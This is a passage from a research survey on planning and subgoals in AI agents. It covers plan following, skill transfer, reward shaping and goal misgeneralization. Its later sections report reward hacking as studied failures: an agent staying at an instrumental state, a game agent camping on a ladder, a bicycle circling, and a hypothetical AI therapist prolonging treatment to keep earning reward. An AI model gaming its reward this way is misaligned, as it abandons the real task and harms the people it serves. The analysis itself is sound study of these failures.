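In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared agents that plan a whole task at once with agents that plan one step at a time. The agents answered questions from databases and documents, such as whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. An agent that plans the whole task writes all four tool calls at once: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company from that entry, and compare the two companies. The harness runs the calls and requests a new plan only if one of them fails, for example by returning no valid result. An agent that plans step by step sees each result before it chooses the next call.

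The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the accuracy of the two methods differed by less than three percentage points. The largest exceptions were Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 15 and 17 points lower on two of the sets with step-by-step planning, and Qwen3-235B, which scored 10 points higher with it on questions that required searching Wikipedia. Questions that needed longer chains of calls were harder for both methods, and step-by-step planning was generally no more accurate on them.

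The difference in token use was clearer. Step-by-step planning typically used two to three times as many input tokens, because the model had to reread the instructions and tool descriptions for every call. Output token use was higher only with GPT-5-mini.

Some agents that planned step by step also got stuck. On the Wikipedia questions, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call at least once in 45.5% of attempts when it planned step by step, compared with 5.9% when it planned the whole task. With a less reliable search tool, the figures were 66.9% and 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing a complete new plan encourages the model to change its approach, while choosing only the next step makes it easy to try the same thing again.

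In classical terms, following a whole plan is like running an option to its end, while planning step by step is like interruption. When a model repeats a failed search, its estimate of the value of trying again is presumably wrong, so the guarantee that interruption never makes results worse doesn't apply.

The questions were well defined, and the harness could easily detect most failures. If a search returned a plausible but wrong company, the agent that had planned the whole task would continue without replanning. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain useful in tasks that require exploration. They didn't test an agent without a plan, so their results concern when to plan and don't show whether planning helps.

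### Whether agents follow their plans

Oota and colleagues asked three models to write plans, then added each plan to the context window of an ordinary agent that was free to ignore it. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in order, allowing other actions in between. On ALFWorld, SWE-bench and Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, agents followed the whole plan in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On WebArena, another set of website tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs.

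Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they completed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps in order, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable, because a longer plan offers more chances to deviate. If an agent follows each step with a probability of 0.8, it will complete about 37% of the shorter plans and 23% of the longer ones. DeepSeek-V4 came close to this pattern, but the other two models' completion rates fell more steeply. The measured rates are rough, because the program's judgements agreed only modestly with those of two human annotators, who agreed with each other only slightly more.

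An agent may deviate from its plan for good reasons, so low compliance doesn't show that plans have no effect. Changing the plan is a better test of its effect. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight versions of its instructions. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, write a patch and validate it. Other versions removed, added or reordered steps, repeated the plan as a reminder, or left it out. The harness supplied these plans, so the results show how agents respond to a plan they are given, but not how closely they follow one they write themselves.

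Removing the step of reproducing the bug had the clearest effect. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced bugs without a plan, but they did so less consistently when their plan omitted this step, and they solved notably fewer tasks than with the standard plan. GPT-5 mini also relied heavily on the validation step, because testing let it find and fix bad patches before submitting them. The instruction to check the work therefore seems to have helped the agent judge whether it had finished.

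Agents did not follow some other changes to the plan. When the plan put writing the patch before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first. Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved success for all four models. Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan can be worse than none. However, some of the largest drops came from DeepSeek-R1, which often failed because it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, and those failures are little evidence of the plans' quality.

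Okcu and colleagues tested more directly whether text controls a model's actions. They took the reasoning from one decision in their maze, inserted it into another, and forced the model to choose a move. The move followed the inserted reasoning. What a model has just written can therefore determine a single action, but a plan written forty turns earlier may have less influence. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) proposes similar tests for stored plans and memories, removing, scrambling or replacing them to see whether the agent's choices change.

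Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how long a plan affects a model's activations. They replayed the same run with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, and compared the activations just before each action. With Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means the activations point in the same direction. The drop doesn't show that the model lost the information in the plan, because after the first action both versions included the agent's own comments on what it was doing, which could restate parts of the plan. With Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over the run.

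In a separate test with Llama-3.1-70B, Mehta and Datta removed older messages from the context during ALFWorld tasks. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% with only the instructions and the four most recent messages, and 20.7% with those and the plan. The plan therefore couldn't replace the rest of the history. A plan may include putting a clean cup in a cabinet, but it doesn't record which cabinets the agent has already opened.

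### Whether plans help most where competence is the limit

The earlier prediction was that explicit subgoals help most when exploration or competence limits an agent, and little when a flat policy already succeeds. The success rates in the harness study fit this at the extremes, since the weakest model gained a lot from the task list and the two strongest gained nothing. The list kept the weakest model going until it attempted a repair, which resembles Nachum and colleagues' finding that hierarchy helps mainly through exploration. But the 120B model didn't benefit from the list, even though it failed more than half its SWE-bench tasks without it.

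The costs fit the prediction less well, since the list made the two strongest models cheaper to run and the weakest one more expensive. This result is not decisive, because the two strongest models still failed about a third of the SWE-bench tasks and the average costs don't separate easy tasks from hard ones. But it shows that a list can help a capable agent stop sooner, a benefit the prediction didn't include.

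Besides agents that were free to ignore their plans, Oota and colleagues tested versions in which the harness enforced a plan by controlling the order of work. One version followed a fixed plan, and another divided the task into subgoals and gave each to a worker. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. It omits a version that tried several plans and chose the best result, because the extra attempts gave it an advantage.

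| Benchmark and model | No plan | Plan in context | Fixed plan, enforced | Subgoals, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 |
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 84.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 71.4 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 |

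Showing the agent a plan without enforcing it made little difference. Enforcing subgoals helped, and the models that did worst without a plan gained the most percentage points on both benchmarks. The pattern is less consistent when gains are measured as the share of failures removed. On SWE-bench, enforcing subgoals removed about 19% of failures for Gemma, 18% for Qwen and 9% for DeepSeek, which fits the prediction. On ALFWorld, it removed 55% for Gemma, 71% for DeepSeek and 38% for Qwen, so the weakest model didn't benefit most.

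A small robotics experiment in *Bridging Thought and Action* (Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues, 2026) had similar results. In its hardest task, a simulated robot had to remember a landmark and later lead the user back to it. Enforcing a stored plan, rather than only showing it to the model, raised successes in 20 trials from 7 to 11 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 10 to 14 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o succeeded in 15 trials either way.

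Stronger models may also benefit if the tasks are hard enough. Xiang and colleagues tested Spine on SWE-Milestone, where agents make a long series of connected changes to a software project. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14 of 98 milestones for $681 with the ordinary Codex harness, and 19 for $461 with the version that used nested subtasks. The smaller Qwen 3.8 27B, in a different harness, improved from 8 to 14. These results fit the prediction if competence is measured relative to the task's difficulty.

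Spine also shortened the average input to GPT-5.6 Sol by 45%, which could explain some of its gain. But two other methods that shortened the input by about 30% completed only 12 and 13 milestones, fewer than ordinary Codex. One of them, AgentDiet, removed details that the agent still needed, and the agent then reread many files. Spine keeps the details of a subtask until the agent closes it, so its advantage may come partly from removing information at a better time.

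## Whether learned subgoals carry over to new tasks

A plan written for one task may be useless on the next. Klissarov and colleagues consider reuse across tasks a main benefit of hierarchy, but whether a subgoal carries over depends on how the agent describes it, how similar the new task is to earlier ones, and how varied those earlier tasks were.

### The classical conditions for reuse

If an agent learns an option for reaching a door at position (9, 4) on its map, that option is useless in a building where (9, 4) is a blank wall, even if a door is in plain view. *Building Portable Options* (Konidaris and Barto, 2007) proposed learning options in *agent-space* instead, using features that are present in every task and always mean the same thing, such as the distance and direction to the nearest door. The coordinates on a particular map belong to *problem-space*, which changes from task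 to task. A *portable option* has its initiation set, policy and termination condition all defined in agent-space, so the agent can use it in a new layout without relearning it. However, such an option can't distinguish two doors that look alike, so a policy with access to the map has to choose between them.

Agents can also use features shared across tasks to carry over knowledge of which states are promising. In *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012), an agent learned a portable shaping function from a sequence of tasks. This function gives extra reward for progress, and it significantly improved performance on a later, related task.

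Even an option that carries over to new tasks has to save at least as much experience as it took to learn. In *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Brunskill and Li (2013) studied an agent whose tasks are drawn at random from a finite set, so later tasks often repeat earlier ones. Their *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2014) gave the first formal analysis of how options affect sample complexity and quantified how much experience they can save over a lifetime of tasks. It also introduced an option-discovery algorithm that aims to minimize the total experience needed across those tasks. The analysis counts each run of an option as one decision, so its results don't convert directly into numbers of individual actions.

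The total number of episodes depends partly on whether the learned options suit later tasks. Suppose, as an invented example, that learning a set of options takes 3,000 extra episodes. A later task takes 1,000 episodes without the options, 600 with them if they suit the task, and 1,200 if they don't, because the agent wastes time trying them.

| Share of later tasks that the options suit | Average saving per task | Tasks needed to recover the cost |
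|---|---|---|
| All | 400 episodes | 8 |
| Half | 100 episodes | 30 |
| A third | 0 | Never |

### A door-opening skill in three new rooms

Suppose an agent has learned to open a door by turning a knob and pushing. In training, the door was always in the east wall. The agent now enters three new rooms.

In the first room, the door is in the north wall. An option defined by map coordinates fails there because it takes the agent to the east wall, where there is no door. A portable option works without changes.

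In the second room, the door slides. The option can start because there is a door, but turning and pushing do nothing. Without a time limit, an option that ends only when the door is open would never end. The subgoal is still correct, so the agent can keep its reward for an open door and relearn only the movements. If sliding the door takes three correct moves, with four choices for each, random attempts succeed one time in 64. An agent learning from scratch, with a reward only at a goal six moves past the door, would need nine correct moves in a row, and random attempts would succeed one time in 262,144.

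The third room has an open archway instead of a door. A portable option that can start only near a door never starts here, so it does no harm. But if the agent has learned that every route begins with opening a door, it may search for one. With γ at 0.9 and the goal six moves away through the archway, the starting position has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the agent searches for twenty moves first, the value falls to 0.9²⁵, or about 0.07.

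The rooms separate the content of a subgoal, the habit of dividing a task into subgoals, and the skill that carries a subgoal out.

| New room | Content ("get the door open") | Habit of dividing the task | Skill (turn and push) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door in another wall | Still correct | Still useful | Works if portable |
| Sliding door | Still correct | Still useful | Fails |
| Open archway | Wrong | Useful if the agent aims for the archway instead | Not needed |

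The training rooms partly cause these failures. When the door is always in the east wall, "go east" and "go to the door" earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to learn one instead of the other. (When the same ambiguity affects the final goal, researchers call the result goal misgeneralization.) Varying the door's position quickly removes the ambiguity. If a designer places each door in one of four walls at random, the chance that five training rooms all have it in the same wall is 1 in 256. The rooms must also vary in the right way, because adding more rooms with doors can't teach the agent what to do in a room without one.

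### Training in one environment and testing in another

Language agents transfer well to new tasks in a familiar environment but poorly to new environments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a game) and BabyAI (a grid world). The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores in percent.

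| Trained in | Score there, before → after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 → 86.5 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 → 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 → 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 → 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 → 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points elsewhere.

Xi and colleagues also tested transfer within each environment, sorting tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. Training only on easy tasks raised that model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5% in WebShop and from 21.4% to 89.7% in ALFWorld, where the hard tasks used the same commands and the same kinds of page or room as the easy ones. In SearchQA, where each question needs different facts, the score on hard tasks rose only from 10.4% to 21.1%.

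Training the 7B model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, its largest gain between environments. In a published example, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. Finding the product was an obvious subgoal for both agents, so they probably differed in search skill. Training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points.

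Training on BabyAI lowered the same model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. In classical terms, the agent had learned from a feature that the new task didn't share. But this can't be the full explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training.

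Another study found that reinforcement learning usually made agents worse in environments other than the one they trained in. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban or ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. In their main comparison, training raised success in the training environment by 20 to 61 points, but success fell in all 12 pairings with a different environment. After training on ALFWorld, for example, it fell from 38.3% to 30.5% in WebShop and from 18.0% to 10.0% in ScienceWorld. Part of the decline came from forgetting skills the model had recently learned by imitating recorded runs from every environment except Sokoban, before reinforcement learning began.

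The same experiments support the classical advice to vary the training tasks. In half of the training episodes, the researchers added irrelevant text to what the agent read, such as the contents of a shopping page on a monitor in an ALFWorld room. This raised average success in the other environments by a relative 6% to 33%, depending on where the agent had trained. But in eight of the nine pairings of training and test environments, success was still lower than before reinforcement learning. The added text taught the agent to ignore distractions without giving it new kinds of task.

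Training in several environments is a more direct way to add variety. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score hardly changed. The model also did well in all five environments when trained on them in turn or mixed together. However, training on a second environment didn't always improve performance in a third. The model scored 38.3% on WebShop after training on TextCraft, but 23.0% after training on TextCraft and then BabyAI.

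These experiments reveal little about the habit of dividing tasks, because neither team required agents to write subgoals. The closest evidence comes from Liu, Guan and colleagues, who found that step-by-step reasoning during training was important for preserving performance in other environments, even though it didn't always help in the training environment. But an agent can reason in writing without setting subgoals. A better test would be to train an agent to write subgoals in ALFWorld, then measure whether the subgoal format helps it in WebShop.

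### Reusing stored skills and plans

Many harnesses let agents reuse stored skills without further training. A stored skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts or reference files. It usually describes several subgoals and how to reach them.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills prepared by people. The skills raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, but success fell on 13 tasks. The skills for those tasks typically prescribed one correct but cumbersome procedure, with no simpler alternative and no explanation of when to use it, so they lacked the equivalent of an initiation set.

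In three of the combinations, the agent wrote its own skills for a task before attempting it, and its success rate was 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Some of the skills were wrong, the agent never opened others, and writing them took effort away from the task. The skills came from the model's existing knowledge rather than from experience with earlier tasks, so the result doesn't rule out agents learning useful skills from practice.

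How far the prepared skills count as transfer is disputed. Li, Liu and colleagues rejected skills that contained the solution to a specific task. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that many still fit their tasks too closely. For a task about flooding, three skills together supplied the data source, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days. They therefore made the conditions more realistic in stages, using 84 of the tasks. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

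| Skills available | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 |
| Tailored skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2 |
| Tailored skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5 |
| A search through about 34,000 skills, including the tailored ones | 40.1 |
| The same search without the tailored skills | 38.4 |
| None | 35.4 |

Most of the decline happened while the tailored skills were still directly available. With distracting skills present, Claude loaded all the tailored ones in only 31% of runs, so its main difficulty was recognizing when a skill applied. Kimi K2.5 had more trouble with skills that didn't fit. When the tailored skills were removed from the search, its success rate fell from 33.5% to 19.8%, slightly below the 21.8% it reached without any skills. Each figure comes from only three runs per task, so differences of two or three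 points from the no-skill results could be due to chance.

Adapting a skill to the new task, by keeping its subgoal but changing how the agent reaches it, can recover some of the loss. Success improved substantially when agents explored the task first and then rewrote the skills they had found, provided those skills were reasonably relevant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has no tailored skills, searching for skills and rewriting them raised Claude's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%.

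Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *IntentCUA*, built adaptation into a system that operates desktop software. It stores plans that users have approved, together with short procedures in which blanks replace specific details such as a web address or a file name. The blanks have much the same purpose as agent-space, since they separate what stays the same from what changes. For a new request, the system does one of three things:

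- If a stored plan matches closely, it fills in the new details and runs the plan.
- If a plan matches partly, it keeps the useful steps and fills the gaps with stored procedures.
- If no plan matches, it writes a new one with stored procedures as examples.

The system completed 74.83% of its test tasks, more than the two earlier systems in the comparison. That figure combines all three cases, so it doesn't show how well partial reuse worked.

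*Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) tested a shared set of skills on robot tasks that agents hadn't used to refine those skills. Refinement raised success by 14 to 32 percentage points on LIBERO-10, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and by 6 to 11.5 points on another set, RoboTwin. On RoboCasa tasks that combined several skills, one model, Astra, raised its success rate from 30.0% to 43.75%, while Gemini's fell from 23.75% to 21.25%. The agents refined both the skills and their method of choosing among them, so the gains could have come from either.

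### Pairing a planner with a new executor

A system can separate a subgoal's content from the skill that carries it out by using a different model for each. In *Option Discovery Using LLM-guided Semantic Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model divides instructions into subgoals, and a reinforcement learner then learns an option for reaching each one. If a new task has a sliding door instead of a hinged one, the subgoal of opening the door stays the same and only the learner has to change.

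A planner can also be paired with an executor it has never trained with. *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking* (2026) describes a navigator that tracks an agent's progress and selects a stored skill for the current stage. With Llama-3.1-8B as a new executor, success over three runs averaged 8.1%, compared with 6.9% without skills. The best run without skills matched the best run with the navigator, so this is weak evidence that the navigator transferred. A simpler method that searched for a skill at every step averaged 2.4%. Poorly timed skills may therefore be worse than no skills, especially for a small model.

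A strong executor can make a planner look better than it is, because it may succeed despite a bad plan. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) therefore runs an expert and a novice executor with and without each plan, and rewards the planner based on how much the plan improves their results. If an executor succeeds 80% of the time alone and 82% with the plan, only the 2-point difference counts toward the reward.

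### What pretraining had already taught

Pretraining is the main obstacle to interpreting all these results. An agent that trains in one household simulator and then succeeds in another may be using subgoals it already knew from pretraining.

Prior exposure to a domain seems to matter a great deal. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) reports strong transfer in mathematics, code and science, which it attributes to their heavy coverage in pretraining, but little in abstract logic. In *SkillsBench*, prepared skills helped less in areas that pretraining probably covers well. They raised success by 9.7 points in mathematics and 28.8 in natural science, from similar baselines of 45.7% and 42.0%.

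Liu, Guan and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they varied the model's earlier training. One version had imitated runs from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, while the other had only a short period of reinforcement learning on WebShop. After both were trained on Sokoban with reinforcement learning, WebShop success fell by 11% of its starting level in the first version and by 56% in the second. But when both were trained on WebShop, success on Sokoban, which wasn't in the imitation data, fell by 36% in the first version and rose by 2% in the second. How well a model keeps an ability through reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on its earlier training, and researchers who test only the final model could mistake the effect of that training for transfer.

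The most basic control is to test the same model on the new tasks before reinforcement learning, as Xi and colleagues did. This accounts for success that came from pretraining, but reinforcement learning might also improve general habits, such as writing commands in the right format. A second control is to train the model on an unrelated task. Training on TextCraft, which has little to do with shopping, raised the WebShop score by 9.7 points, while training on SearchQA raised it by 18.5. So perhaps half of the SearchQA gain came from practice at searching, and the rest from general improvement as an agent.

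The equivalent control for stored skills is to compare an agent that keeps its skills with an identical one that starts afresh, so that any difference comes from what the first agent stored. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does this with five sequences of 100 related subtasks. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) has an agent create a skill once for each of 20 tasks, then tests it on several versions of that task. This measures reuse when a task's details change, but not reuse on a different task.

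Researchers could also swap parts of a trained and an untrained agent on a new task. If the trained agent's written subgoals help an untrained executor, the content of the subgoals has transferred. If a trained executor outperforms an untrained one given the same subgoals, the executor's skill has transferred. Testing all four combinations of subgoals and executors would show how much each contributes.

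Environments with invented objects and rules would further reduce the help from pretraining, but they may leave reinforcement learning with few or no successes to learn from. On ScienceWorld, Llama-3.1-8B scored near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, until the researchers trained it to imitate expert runs. A useful test environment therefore needs subgoals that the model doesn't already know but can occasionally reach by trial and error.

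## When a subgoal is pursued after it has stopped being useful

An agent that has learned to open doors may look for a door even in a room it could leave through an open archway. Further training in such rooms would probably correct this, because searching for a door delays the reward. The problem is harder to correct when the reward function mistakenly rewards the subgoal, because more training then reinforces the mistake. Marklund and colleagues worked out how small an error in the reward function can be and still cause this problem.

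### How a small error in the reward leads to the worst policy

Their example has three states, and the agent can choose to move or to stay:

- The *common state* gives a reward of 0. If the agent chooses to move, it reaches the instrumental state with probability ε and otherwise remains where it is.
- The *instrumental state* gives a reward of −1. Moving leads to the terminal state, and staying keeps the agent in place.
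- The *terminal state* gives a large reward M. Whatever the agent does there, it returns to the common state on the next step.

The agent should maximize its average reward per step, without discounting. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves spends, on average, 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others, so it earns 19 every 102 steps. Suppose the designer trains the agent on a *proxy reward* that is correct except at the instrumental state, where it gives 1 instead of −1.

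| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 19/102, or about 0.19 | 21/102, or about 0.21 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the instrumental state and stay there | −1 | 1 |

Under the proxy, staying at the instrumental state is about five times as good as completing the cycle, because the agent can collect the small reward on every step but the large one only about once in 102 steps. Staying is the worst possible policy under the true reward. The proxy favors staying whenever its reward at the instrumental state is above 0.198, which is less than 1% of the terminal reward.

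The result depends on how hard it is to return to the terminal state. If ε were 0.5, a cycle would take only four steps on average, and the proxy reward at the instrumental state would have to exceed 6.67 for staying to be the best policy.

Marklund and colleagues define the error in terms of value. Because there is no discounting here, they use *relative value*, the total reward the agent can expect from a state after subtracting the best achievable average for each step. With the common state set to 0, the instrumental state has a relative value of 18.6 and the terminal state 19.8. The instrumental state is worth nearly as much as the terminal one because it is only a step away. A proxy r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with the value V if

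c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. The constants c and k allow for rescaling and shifting the rewards, neither of which affects which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. If β is 0.1, the proxy rewards for the three states are 0, 0.96 and 19.98, close to those in the example. In this environment, any β above about 0.06 is enough to make staying at the instrumental state the best policy under the proxy.

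The main theorem applies to any minimum degree of conflation β, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the proxy has a true average reward of −1. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a β of 0.1, M must exceed 900, but the example shows that the same thing can happen when M is only 20.

### How value gets into a learned reward

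A designer may add this kind of error to speed up learning, but it can also come from human judgements. Suppose a person compares two moves from the same state and prefers the one that leads to a better position. A common reward-learning method assumes that the preferred move earned more reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. With ε at 0.01, an agent trained on that reward would stay at the instrumental state whenever M exceeded about 1.01. Comparing longer stretches of behaviour produces a mixture of reward and value.

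The proof assumes that people estimate value correctly and choose according to a particular formula, but a similar failure has occurred in practice. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which an agent was trained to play Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the reward function rewarded it for being close to success, and finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the rewards.

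They also give a hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one standard treatment, patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts might reward each short success. A cured patient needs no more therapy and so produces no more reward, so the best policy under that function could be to repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

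### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

The classical solution is *potential-based reward shaping*, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent therefore earns a bonus for reaching a state with a higher potential and pays a penalty for leaving it.

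In the key-and-door maze, a reward of 0.2 for every step with the key made it best to stand still forever. Suppose the designer instead sets the potential to 0.5 in every state where the agent holds the key and to 0 everywhere else, including at the goal. With γ at 0.9, the extra rewards are:

| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Picking up the key | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| Any later move before the goal, or standing still | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 |
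| Reaching the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

If the agent picks up the key and then stands still forever, the later penalties add up to −0.45 after discounting, which cancels the bonus. If it goes to the goal instead, the small penalties and the final −0.5 also cancel the bonus, however many moves it takes. The agent gets an immediate signal that picking up the key is useful, but it gains nothing overall by keeping the key.

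The same cancellation happens with any potential, because the formula adds each state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. Over an episode of N steps, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows, the extra rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The agent's actions can't affect the potential of the first state. If the final potential is zero, or the episode continues forever with γ below 1, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016) presents the proof using the Bellman equation in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by Φ(s), so the actions keep the same order.

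Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward for moving between states can make a worse policy look best in some environments if it doesn't have this form. A designer who uses such a reward therefore has to know more about the task. Klassen cites a 1998 failure in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards its destination but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. With a potential that rose towards the destination, a full circle would have earned no extra reward.

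The method also works for subgoals. In one of the original experiments, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose by a fixed amount for each flag. The ideal potential is the value function, which makes all the shaped values zero and lets the agent choose the best action by looking only one step ahead. In the three-state example, the numbers that cause the worst behaviour as rewards would therefore be ideal as potentials. The agent would earn a bonus for entering the instrumental state, but nothing extra for staying there.

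An inaccurate potential is still safe in this sense, although it can slow learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed depends on the choice of potential. Shaping also preserves the ranking of all other policies, so a policy close to the best under the shaped reward is also close to the best under the true one. An agent that stops training early may still be far from the best under both, for example because it has learned to seek the bonus but not yet what to do afterward.

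### When milestone rewards break the guarantee

Many milestone rewards are bonuses that the agent keeps even if it undoes the milestone, so an agent that can reach the milestone again can collect the bonus repeatedly. Giving the bonus only once per episode prevents this, but the agent can still prefer a route with many milestones to one that is more likely to succeed. Feudal reinforcement learning rewards a worker for obeying its manager, whether or not this helps with the task, so maximizing the worker's reward isn't guaranteed to maximize success at the task either.

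The guarantee can also fail when an episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two final states. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no true reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when the agent runs out of time, fixes this.

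Time limits matter for language agents because these agents often run out of turns. Suppose a task has four milestones, each of which raises the potential by 0.25, and success earns 1. One approach always reaches three milestones and then runs out of turns, while another skips the milestones and succeeds half the time. If the agent keeps its bonuses, the first approach earns 0.75 and the second averages 0.5, even though the first never completes the task. Setting the final potential to zero removes the 0.75. MiRA's reward for predicted progress has a milder form of this problem, because a failed run can keep part of a bonus worth at most 0.3.

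This correction has a drawback for language agents trained with GRPO, which in its simplest form compares only the total rewards of the attempts in a group. If every attempt starts in the same state and the final potential is zero, correct shaping changes every total by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the change. A milestone bonus can help plain GRPO learn from a group of failed attempts only if some of them keep more of the bonus than others, which the guarantee rules out. Algorithms that assign credit turn by turn can still benefit from correct shaping, because they use the timing of the rewards as well as the total.

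Many systems also learn their potential during training, but the standard guarantee assumes a potential that doesn't change over time, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. According to Grześ, earlier work extended the guarantee to changing potentials under fairly mild conditions. Bahrpeyma still lists as unresolved how the speed of changes in the shaping relates to the learner's stability.

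### Keys that the agent doesn't need

An agent can also learn to pursue a means as an end even when the reward is correct. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests in a maze, with one key needed for each chest. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use. This is a case of goal misgeneralization. Pursuing keys as a means and pursuing them as an end had led to the same behaviour in training, so the reward didn't distinguish between them.

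Those agents had no pretraining, so they must have learned to seek keys from the reward. A language agent may already associate keys with progress. Arghal and colleagues tested this with the language model GPT-OSS-20B, which had to reach a goal in a grid in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

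The second figure, 75%, is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from a small number of mistakes. The model made the best move about 97% of the time. In open space, two of the four possible moves usually bring an agent closer to any given cell, so even random mistakes would often take it towards the key. The test also had no matching grid without a key to show how often the model would have passed through the key's cell anyway.

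Another test did have such a control. The grid offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, while an agent unaffected by the key would probably have done so about half the time. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The key therefore seems to have influenced the model's choice of route, at least when picking it up added no steps.

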